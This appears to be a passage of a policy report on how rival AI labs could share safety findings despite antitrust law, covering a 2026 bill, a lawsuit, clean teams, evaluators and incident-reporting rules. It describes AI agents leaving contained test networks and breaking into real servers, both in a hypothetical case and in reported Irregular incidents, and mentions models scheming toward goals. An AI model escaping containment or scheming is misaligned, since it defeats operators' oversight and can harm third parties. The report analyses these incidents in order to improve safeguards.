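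The 2015 Act doesn't help in the evaluation case, because a biology test has nothing to do with the security of a computer system. It may help in the incident case, because it covers security vulnerabilities and the contractor's open link is one. Lab A could probably rely on the Act to tell Lab B about the link, though not to discuss why its agent wandered off.

The Act has become awkward to rely on because Congress wrote it to expire after ten years. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Anything companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected, but Lab A's lawyers would have to check for a further renewal before sending a new message, and the incident case leaves little time for that.

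General guidance has become scarcer too. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC's vote was three to two, and Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, dissented. The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement. They had issued no guidance on AI security risks when Just Security published its article, after the new AI bill came out in July 2026.

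A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security notes that both often take months. Companies can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the government of a joint research venture, but this suits formal contracts better than urgent messages between researchers.

European Union rules are somewhat stricter about the exchange itself. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), a company can create a violation just by revealing its future plans to a rival, because the Commission presumes that the rival will use the information unless the rival objects. But EU law exempts an agreement if the companies prove that its benefits reach consumers, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition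 remains.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, which gives engineers some idea of what they may discuss.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

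On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, modeled partly on the 2015 Act. The bill would exempt two activities by competitors from antitrust law: exchanging information or assistance relating to a covered AI security risk, and agreeing to delay or limit an AI model to reduce such a risk. It covers six categories of risk.

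| Covered risk | Does it fit the evaluation case? | Does it fit the incident case? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, develops or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | No | No |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Yes | Possibly, since the agent broke into a real server |
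| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security, health or safety | No | Only if the server belongs to, say, a power company |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down | No | Probably, since the agent left a network that should have contained it |
| AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the dangers above | No | No |
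| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates one of the dangers above or serves one of the four countries | No | No: the AI was the intruder |

Near misses should qualify, because the definition covers the potential for these harms. The incident would count even though Lab A's monitor stopped the agent before it did any damage.

Lab A would also have to show that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Lab A knows that its warning could delay a competitor's launch. If a plaintiff found an email in which a Lab A executive looked forward to that delay, the exemption would be in doubt. Lab A would have the burden of proof, but would only need to show that its account was more likely true than not.

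The exemption is a defense, so Lab A could still face a lawsuit and would have to use the exemption to win it. This won't fully reassure a lawyer whose main fear is years of litigation.

Lab B would get the exemption only if it used the method for safety and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The U.S. Senate text doesn't make Lab A's protection depend on whether Lab B meets these conditions. But it gives Lab A no new way to find out whether Lab B has used the search tool and self-checking to improve its product.

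The bill's exemption for sharing doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information, so a cautious lawyer might remove from a warning the fact that Lab A spent $2,000 on its new elicitation. The warning would then be less useful, because it would no longer show how cheaply somebody else could bring out the same ability.

The exemption for sharing doesn't permit boycotts either. In the incident case, Lab A could tell the other labs about the contractor's open link, and each lab could decide for itself whether to keep using the contractor. If the labs jointly decided to drop it, the contractor would have a reason to sue them.

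Labs that wanted to agree on a delay would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need permission or have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing, so for a delay, the main protections against abuse are the exclusive-purpose test, the notice and the threat of an injunction.

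The Attorney General could ask a court to stop either activity if the labs failed to prove their purpose. The court could also stop the activity if the Attorney General showed that the labs' actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. In the evaluation case, that might happen if Lab A sent its biology method to a dozen companies with poor security.

The bill deals only with antitrust, while the 2015 Act also shields companies from some other lawsuits over sharing and restricts how regulators may use what companies send the government. Lab A's biggest legal worry in the incident case is that its agent logged in to someone else's server without permission, and the bill wouldn't help with that.

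The bill is still a proposal. Congress had not enacted an exemption by September 18, when four customers sued the labs, and antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether it should.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The customers want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

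The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for labs to coordinate a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis) endorsed it the same day. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs also point to a working group of company representatives that they say has met regularly since July.

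The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price increase. They don't claim that listed prices rose, and they concede that the slowdown hasn't yet affected any product on sale. They also accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons and that the companies may ask Congress for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

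Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs use both remarks against the companies. They argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a cautious lab will hesitate to ask in public whether a safety exchange is legal.

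The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because executives who all say progress should be slower may simply share an opinion. The plaintiffs allege that Altman also committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which is probably their best evidence. Joint lobbying for regulation is generally lawful.

The case is about delay, but it could still discourage sharing. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the companies' internal records and their messages to each other. A warning like Lab A's would obviously interest them, especially if Lab B postponed its launch a week after receiving it.

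No court had ruled on any of the claims by October 3, when Levine last updated the account. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23.

### Who wants an exemption

Supporters of legal protection, including Felstead, argue that legal uncertainty alone can stop labs from sharing findings. According to Just Security, employees at leading developers often privately blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration, and smaller developers can afford less legal advice. The article calls antitrust fears "a central factor" in the problem. Its writers have an interest in the outcome, since they developed a similar proposal and their institute advised the bill's sponsors. They also admit that competition and personal rivalries play a part.

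Antitrust specialists are less keen on an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects short answers from experts of varied politics, most of whom rejected a special law but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That expert also cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all.

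Quick guidance would work well in the evaluation case, because the warning is probably legal already and Lab A mostly needs someone to confirm that. It would be less help to a lab that fears private lawsuits, as the 2014 statement showed.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect the companies' motives. FTC chair Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for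 such powerful companies. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Nearly all of this criticism is about a coordinated slowdown. The Chamber asked its experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would think of a law that only protected warnings. The July bill covers both warnings and delays, and opposition to the delays could keep the part about sharing from passing. Splitting the bill would probably make the sharing half easier to pass, but the bill's supporters would lose something they consider important, because they also want labs to be able to stagger releases and give the government more time to test models.

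### How much of the silence is due to the law?

Distillation offers the clearest evidence that antitrust law matters. Meserole said in June that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not even discussed countermeasures. Rivalry can't easily explain this, since all of them want the copying to stop.

The commercial value of elicitation methods is more likely than antitrust law to be the main obstacle to sharing capability findings. Antitrust law leaves labs about equally free to share jailbreaks and elicitation methods, because neither reveals prices or release dates. If the law were the main obstacle, the Forum's members should find jailbreaks as hard to share as capability findings, yet of the two only jailbreaks appear among its public examples. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Forum may keep its most sensitive exchanges secret, and a capability finding is harder to describe without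 hinting at an unreleased model.

The law therefore seems to explain why labs avoid discussing joint action and why they take so long to approve simple messages. Rivalry better explains why they would keep a finding like Lab A's to themselves. Lehane said in September that OpenAI needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. His statement also suggests that the law is less of an obstacle when companies want to cooperate, although the customers sued three days later. If the July bill passed, Lab A's lawyers could approve the warning much faster, but Lab A would still have a commercial reason to withhold it.

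## Could a clean team pass on the warning?

A clean team could remove most of the commercial detail from Lab A's warning and confirm that the warning is true before anyone else at Lab B reads it. But it couldn't protect Lab A's most valuable secret, the basic idea of the new elicitation method, because Lab B needs that idea. Companies developed clean teams for mergers, where the secrets are mostly prices, costs and plans, which a summary can hide much more easily.

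### Why merging companies use clean teams

A company that wants to buy a competitor has to look at its costs, contracts and plans to work out what the business is worth. But the two companies go on competing until the deal closes, and the deal may fall through. If the buyer's sales managers have seen the other company's prices, they can't unlearn them. The buyer therefore gives this information to a small walled-off group, which tells management only what it needs to decide on the deal.

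Antitrust law gives merging companies another reason to be careful about what they share. In the United States, they must notify the government of a large merger and then wait while it reviews the deal. A buyer that takes control before the waiting period ends commits a violation called gun jumping, and an exchange of sensitive information can help prove it.

The exchange can also be illegal by itself. In their advice to merging companies, FTC staff cite two hair transplant companies whose chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future products, minimum prices and expansion plans. The agency didn't challenge the merger, but it did bring a charge over the exchange.

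### How the protocol works

The FTC's advice and several law firms' guides describe much the same procedure.

1. The companies sign a written agreement that sets out who may see the sensitive data and what they may do with it. The clean team gets stricter rules than other staff who are working on the deal.
2. Outside lawyers vet the members, including anyone who joins later. The FTC's staff would exclude everybody responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. That leaves outside lawyers, consultants and employees in other roles, and a company can also use retired staff or move someone to a different job.
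3. The lawyers sort the data. Public, combined and historical figures carry less risk, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. Current prices, costs and plans go only to the clean team, and only if they help answer a specific question about the deal.
4. The data go into a separate store, and members may not download or email them. Somebody also checks whether a reader could work out a secret by combining several harmless documents.
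5. The team writes a report for management that leaves out names and replaces individual figures with totals or averages.
6. A lawyer reads every report before it leaves the team and removes anything still sensitive. Jones Day (2018), another law firm, would have antitrust lawyers police the whole flow of information.
7. If something gets out, the lawyers stop the exchange and find out who used the information. The FTC's staff suggest confessing before the agency finds out for itself.
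8. When the talks end, the recipients destroy the documents, preferably along with their own analyses. If the deal has collapsed, members usually also face a cooling-off period. For a set time they can't work in a part of the business that competes with the other company, according to The In-House Lawyer's *M&A impacts of recent antitrust focus on pre-closing integration*.

### When the wall leaks, or nobody builds one

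When the American health insurer UnitedHealth bought its competitor PacifiCare in 2005, its safeguards on confidential information had some gaps, but it still won in court. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois describes two confidentiality agreements. One limited confidential material to the team examining the deal, and the other limited highly confidential material to a smaller clean team. PacifiCare's outside lawyers also checked its documents before UnitedHealth could see them.

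The companies didn't always follow these rules. An actuary working for UnitedHealth, who apparently wasn't formally on the team, met PacifiCare's staff and learned the company's average bids for a new government drug program. He then wrote a summary that included PacifiCare's expected profit margin. He rushed to finish it so that lawyers could remove anything sensitive, but the court record doesn't show whether they saw it. He later withdrew from all work on the drug program, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2011).

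Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had separate contracts with both insurers, and PacifiCare's had lower rates. After the merger, UnitedHealth dropped its own contract and used PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired during their merger talks to push down its rates. It lost without a trial in 2009 and again on appeal in 2011.

UnitedHealth was helped by the fact that its executives had received only descriptions such as "higher" or "roughly", according to Manatt's *Cautious Due Diligence Defeats Allegations of Conspiracy and Gun Jumping*. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges* adds that the manager in charge of pharmacy contracts never received the prices. Winning was still expensive, as the case involved 62 depositions and a dozen expert reports, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan.

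Altice, a telecoms company, had no clean team when it bought PT Portugal. It signed the contract in December 2014 and got the European Commission's approval the following April. Before the approval, PT Portugal had told Altice its profit margin, its network expansion plans and its future pricing strategies, according to JD Supra. The law firm Noerr points out that the Commission specifically criticized the lack of clean teams or similar safeguards.

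The Commission fined Altice twice, €62.25 million each time. In *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c. Commission européenne* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union left one fine unchanged and reduced the other to €52.9 million, for a total of about €115 million. According to the judgment, the Commission first learned from the press that executives of the two companies had met.

The American oil producers XCL, Verdun and EP Energy went further. XCL and Verdun, which were under common management, agreed in July 2021 to buy EP for about $1.4 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), XCL immediately stopped EP from drilling new wells, and Verdun told EP to raise some customers' prices. EP also had to give sensitive information to the buyers' business staff. The conduct lasted 94 days. The companies settled for $5.68 million, a record penalty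 for this kind of violation, and a court approved the settlement in February 2026.

Both penalties were mainly for taking control too early, so they don't show what the penalty for a leak alone would be. Labs that aren't merging can't commit that violation, but the cases still show that it matters who received the information and whether they could use it to compete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) lets the oil companies share sensitive data in future deals under four main conditions. Antitrust lawyers must supervise, recipients may use the data only to examine or plan the deal, nobody directly responsible for sales, pricing or marketing may see it, and recipients must delete it if the deal fails.

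### The evaluation case

Labs would have to exclude different people from a clean team than merging companies do. The biggest risk in a merger is the sales manager, but at Lab B it is a researcher who trains models or designs products, because that person could immediately use Lab A's elicitation method.

Lab B's clean team might consist of two outside biosecurity specialists, an independent engineer who builds model tests, a lawyer, and one Lab B safety employee with no part in training or release planning. Lab A would put its prompts, tool settings, scores and transcripts on a computer that only the team could access.

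The team would first check the finding. The higher score might only mean that the model had used its search tool to find the test's answers online. The engineer could look for this in the transcripts, which Lab B's managers would never see. If the result held up, the team would draft a message like this one:

> Another developer has found that a common test for help with biological weapons can miss a serious danger. Its model passed at first, but did well enough to require stronger safeguards when given a search tool and told to check and redo its drafts. A small group could afford to copy this. We recommend repeating your own test with both additions before you rely on an earlier pass. We have examined the records and believe the finding.

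A lawyer would compare the message with Lab A's file before releasing it.

| In Lab A's file | In the message |
|---|---|
| Scores of 38 and 64, and a threshold of 60 | The model passed, then needed stronger safeguards |
| A cost of about $2,000 | A small group could afford it |
| The prompts, the search tool's settings and the number of rounds of checking | A search tool, and instructions to check and redo drafts |
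| The names of Lab A and its model, and the fact that the model is unreleased | "Another developer" and "its model" |
| The planned release date and Lab A's next steps | Nothing |
| The test questions and the model's answers | Nothing, since they could help someone build a weapon |

The message gives Lab B enough information to repeat its test properly. It is also easier to believe than a direct message from Lab A, because people who don't work for Lab A have read the evidence. This credibility is the clean team's biggest advantage in the evaluation case, since Lab B might otherwise suspect Lab A of trying to delay Lab B's launch.

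The warning protects secrecy less well. The team has removed the details of the elicitation method, which may have taken Lab A weeks to get right, but competent engineers can do a lot with the basic idea. Leaving out Lab A's name may not help much either. The FTC's staff warn merging companies that redaction takes more effort in a market with only a few well-known competitors. If only two labs have joined the arrangement, the other lab will know that "another developer" means Lab A.

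Lab A could protect the method better by letting the clean team run the improved test on Lab B's model and tell Lab B only whether the model had crossed the threshold. Lab B would be opening an unreleased model to the team rather than to a competitor, but it would have to agree not to read the test logs, and it would need the team to rerun the test whenever it changed its safeguards. This is slower and more awkward than sending a six-sentence warning, but it would be worthwhile if the elicitation method were very valuable to Lab A or dangerous to circulate.

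Six weeks is enough if the team already exists. Its members could probably read the file, check the transcripts and clear a message within a week or two. Setting one up from nothing would be much harder, given that the Frontier Model Forum's members needed about a year to prepare their agreement.

A clean team gives Lab A some legal protection, because the message contains no release dates and the lawyer can show why each detail is there. It would also be an obvious way for Lab B to meet the July bill's condition that recipients have reasonable internal controls. But a company with a careful protocol can still be sued, as UnitedHealth was.

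Destroying the file afterwards, as companies routinely do after a failed merger, could get the labs into legal trouble. Companies generally have to preserve documents that may be relevant to a lawsuit they face or expect. Four of the largest developers are already defending *Buist v. Anthropic*, so their lawyers might insist on keeping the record that Lab A wants deleted.

### The incident case

A clean team is too slow for the first warning about the contractor, and there is little for it to hide. Lab B needs something like this:

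> A practice network from this contractor had an open internet connection, and an agent used it to reach a real company's server. Check every outside connection before you use the contractor's networks again. Search your past tests for traffic that left the network.

The real message would name the contractor. It would leave out Lab A's name, the eleven minutes the agent spent on the server, the server's owner, the weak password and the layout of Lab A's test systems. A lawyer could approve it in an hour, especially if the labs had agreed on a template beforehand. If five people had to meet first, another lab might run its agents on the same network that night, before the warning went out.

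Lab B might still identify the sender by asking the contractor who its other customers are, or by noticing which lab had suddenly stopped using it. That matters less here than in the evaluation case, because Lab B would learn that Lab A had been careless but not how to build a better model.

The clean team could do more useful work in the following weeks. It could read the agent's full transcript to find out why the agent left the practice network and what Lab A had told it to do. If several labs handed over records of similar events, the team could look for a common cause and report it without saying which lab had which problem.

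### What the team remembers

Merger clean teams don't last long. UnitedHealth and PacifiCare completed their merger within a year of their first talks, and the oil companies took eight months from signing to closing. Once a merger closes, both sets of secrets belong to the same owner and no longer have to be kept apart.

Rival labs never reach that point, because they keep competing and each new model brings new findings. They are permanently in the position of companies whose merger has fallen through. In a case about aluminum tubes, the FTC argued that an exchange of sensitive information could do even more harm, for longer, in that situation.

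Memory is also a bigger problem for labs. An accountant who has read a list of 5,000 prices will forget nearly all of them, so deleting the file removes the information. But Lab A's idea fits into one sentence, and a member of Lab B's team who never mentioned it could still be influenced by it when a colleague asked how to improve a chemistry product.

Merger lawyers staff clean teams with people who can't use what they remember. Hughes Hubbard's *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* advises against including anyone whose decisions the information could influence, even if the deal is dropped. A large insurer, for example, can find an actuary who doesn't negotiate with pharmacies. An AI developer would have a harder time finding someone who can judge an elicitation method but couldn't help a team build models, because the two jobs require largely the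 same skills.

Cooling-off periods help, but they take scarce experts off model development. Suppose Lab B has eight employees who can judge a biology finding, and each warning keeps two of them off that work for six months. Four warnings in half a year would take up all eight. Six months might be long enough to protect many secrets, since foreign developers now match leading American models in four to six months. But ambitious researchers won't be eager to volunteer if it means missing a generation of models.

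Clean team members may also leave for another lab. Lab B can keep its own employee away from certain projects, but it can't control what that person does at Lab C. A confidentiality agreement still applies after the move, but Lab A would struggle to prove that the person had broken it. Non-compete agreements are little help, because California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based, generally refuses to enforce them.

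Labs could instead use outside experts, such as academics or independent testers. These experts have no product to improve, but many consult for labs or hope to work at one, and a useful outsider needs recent experience with frontier models. The contract would have to restrict their later work too, and few academics would accept that without generous pay.

A standing panel would solve the speed problem, since the labs could vet its members once and call on them at short notice. It would also make Lab A harder to identify if many labs took part. But the members would gradually learn every participating lab's secrets, which would make them attractive to thieves and recruiters. If they stayed away from model development to protect those secrets, their expertise would go out of date, perhaps within a year or two. The labs could rotate members to keep the panel's skills fresh, but each rotation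 would send someone who knew several labs' secrets back onto the job market.

Some developers may already use walls like these internally, but outsiders can't tell whether the Frontier Model Forum's unpublished agreement requires a recipient to keep a warning away from the people who train its models. For a finding like Lab A's, such a rule would probably help more than a general promise not to misuse the information, because fewer people would learn the idea and Lab A would know who they were. Those people still couldn't forget what they had learned.

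## Can a trusted intermediary hold the secrets and pass on the warning?

An intermediary that already tests several labs' models could deliver Lab A's biology warning without telling Lab B that Lab A had issued one. It would add the search tool and the self-checking to its standard test, and Lab B would learn of the danger from its own model's result. No existing body is clearly free to do this. Independent evaluators and government institutes see the relevant material but have no known duty to warn competitors. Regulators receive reports on a narrow set of incidents and have few ways to pass them on.

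Unlike a clean team, a trusted intermediary has its own staff, so the labs don't have to lend it experts who will later go back to building models.

### How an intermediary handles a warning

1. Lab A sends its finding and records through a secure channel. A contract lists who may read them and what the intermediary may release.
2. The intermediary's staff check the finding by reading the logs or rerunning the test.
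3. They look for the same problem in other labs' reports and in any other models they can test.
4. They apply a release rule that the labs agreed on before anyone knew whom it would affect. Causes and remedies might go to every lab within a day, and a general description of a test method only to safety staff at labs with similar models. Names, scores and release dates would go to nobody.
5. They send the alert, and each recipient tells them privately whether it found the problem too.

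Two labs can't make the comparison in step 3 by talking to each other. Anthropic found three incidents in its 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Suppose six labs each run 47,000 tests and face the same risk. Each lab should expect one incident, but it has a 37% chance of seeing none and only a 26% chance of seeing two or more, so most labs would miss the problem or take it for a fluke. A body that collected and read all six labs' records would have a 98% chance of seeing at least two.

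Step 4 will cause the most arguments. If Lab A can veto an alert, the intermediary will mostly pass on what Lab A would have told its rivals anyway. But if Lab A has no say, its lawyers may advise it to send nothing. A workable compromise might give Lab A a day to correct factual errors but no power to block an alert that fits the rule.

### Four kinds of holder

| Holder | What it can see | Who can put pressure on it | Technical skill | Can it warn other labs? |
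|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Whatever models and records each lab agrees to show it | The labs, which control its access | High | As far as its contracts allow |
| Government institute | Some unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | The government of the day | High, but the American one has little money | Possibly, but it has no known duty to |
| Regulator | Written reports of serious incidents | Legislators and courts | Mostly untested | Usually only through summaries |
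| Industry standards authority | Whatever its members agree to report | The members that fund it | Probably high | If its rules provide for it |

The best-known independent evaluators are METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests them for scheming. Both have tested models from several developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for such audits rather than carrying them out.

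What an evaluator may tell Lab B depends on its contract with Lab A, and these contracts are rarely public. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that its agreement with OpenAI required the company's communications and legal staff to review and approve the text. METR added that this wasn't true of its other reports. An evaluator that needs such approval isn't free to warn a competitor.

Evaluators can warn everyone by publishing. In December 2024, Apollo reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sometimes schemed to achieve a goal Apollo had given them. Apollo could safely describe that behavior in public, but an evaluator could not safely publish Lab A's biology method.

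Some critics think the labs rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). They would like established security firms to be involved. But an established firm would depend on the labs for access, as METR does, and might also depend on them for fees.

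Government institutes are in a stronger position because they don't need the labs' money. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It promised each company feedback on its own models, but did not mention in its announcement any duty to warn the other company.

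CAISI also has access to expertise that a private evaluator would struggle to hire. An evaluator has to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone build a weapon, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. CAISI's task force on national security testing began with the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories among its members, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

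But the center is poorly equipped to hold rivals' secrets. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the center might soften its findings to please the industry. A lab might also worry that its warning would reach political appointees who would use it for other purposes.

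*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during a limited release of about two weeks. Outsiders can't tell what would happen if such a test exposed a danger common to other labs' models. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

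The Trade Secrets Act makes the problem worse, because federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets unless a law authorizes the disclosure. The Act would protect Lab A's elicitation method, but even an official who understood the danger might hesitate to describe the method to Lab B. Before handing anything over, Lab A would need to agree in writing on what CAISI could pass on.

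The UK's AI Security Institute came closest to finding a problem common to two labs' models in its July test, when agents from both labs went beyond the permitted scope. But the institute had built the test environment itself, so it could describe the failure publicly without revealing a lab's test setup.

### The incident case has a real counterpart

Irregular is a private company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. Irregular described the four cases as a single issue, but the companies announced them separately, Google last, in September.

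Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, whose test machines had a working internet connection even though Claude's instructions said otherwise.

Irregular could warn its customers within days because it knew who they were and what they were using. No lab needed to know which of its rivals used the same contractor. If Lab A reports the open link to its contractor, the contractor can close it for everybody that night and, without naming Lab A, tell its other customers to search their records.

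The public record doesn't show whether Irregular told each customer that others had the same problem. A lab that doesn't know three others are affected may spend a week studying its own model instead of looking for a fault in the shared environment.

Irregular also had reasons to say little in public, because its own arrangements were partly at fault and the affected labs were its clients. On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. It had already told Google by then. Other developers therefore did not learn until September that a fourth company was affected.

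The labs could fix much of this by contract. Each could require any shared contractor to tell all its customers about a fault within 24 hours, and to send the same notice to an independent body that could warn everyone else. This would do Lab A almost no harm, because the contractor would be the one admitting a mistake. It wouldn't help if the contractor hid the fault or failed to notice it, so Lab A should also be free to send the notice itself.

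### What regulators receive

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI developers to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act sets a similar basic duty for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
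| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test for this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's definition | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
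| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Confidential reports | Officials must protect trade secrets |
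| Route back to rivals | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 | No duty to warn them | No routine sharing |

Illinois passed its own AI safety law in July 2026. All of these laws were meant mainly to inform governments, so they do little for Lab B.

In the incident case, Lab A probably wouldn't have to report anything to California, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive anyone. California officials said the much more serious Hugging Face breach also fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

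GovAI recommends adding near misses to the mandatory regimes and making sure other developers hear the lessons. Some researchers already include near misses in their definitions of an incident, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does.

None of the three regimes covers the evaluation case, because a test result isn't an incident. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so California might learn of Lab A's finding from those summaries. The state may pass them to other parts of government, but it has no procedure for telling Lab B.

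Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing New York's reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Labs would not have to explain the same event to several states, but more officials would see the confidential reports without the reports reaching rivals' safety teams.

Federal officials have moved toward a broader definition. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsiders are harmed.

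Lab A's eleven minutes would therefore count as a control incident rather than a near miss. Under the federal definition, a near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but never becomes one. If Lab A's staff had found the open link before the agent did, that might have been a near miss.

Under the guidance, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of its ten headings mentions competitors, though a public report would reach them. Officials may fill this gap later, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

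Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House has told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and that a senior defense official is designing the process. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, information that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The people who write such reports, and their lawyers, will know this.

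Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub, probably at NIST, and asked what a lab would do if it found a novel dangerous capability. A Senate bill from July 2026, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary reporting system.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a more promising way for a warning to reach rivals. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model was safe enough. If it later discovered an incident that weakened a claim in that case, it would have to report the incident to the agency within 24 hours. The agency could then make security demands of all relevant developers, not only the one that reported.

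This would cover the evaluation example if Lab A had already relied on the old biology test in its own case. The new score would weaken that case, and the agency could see that Lab B's case relied on a similar test and order Lab B to repeat the test before release. But this would require a government agency with considerable power over every frontier developer, which neither the labs nor the current administration seems eager to create.

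### A standards authority run by the labs

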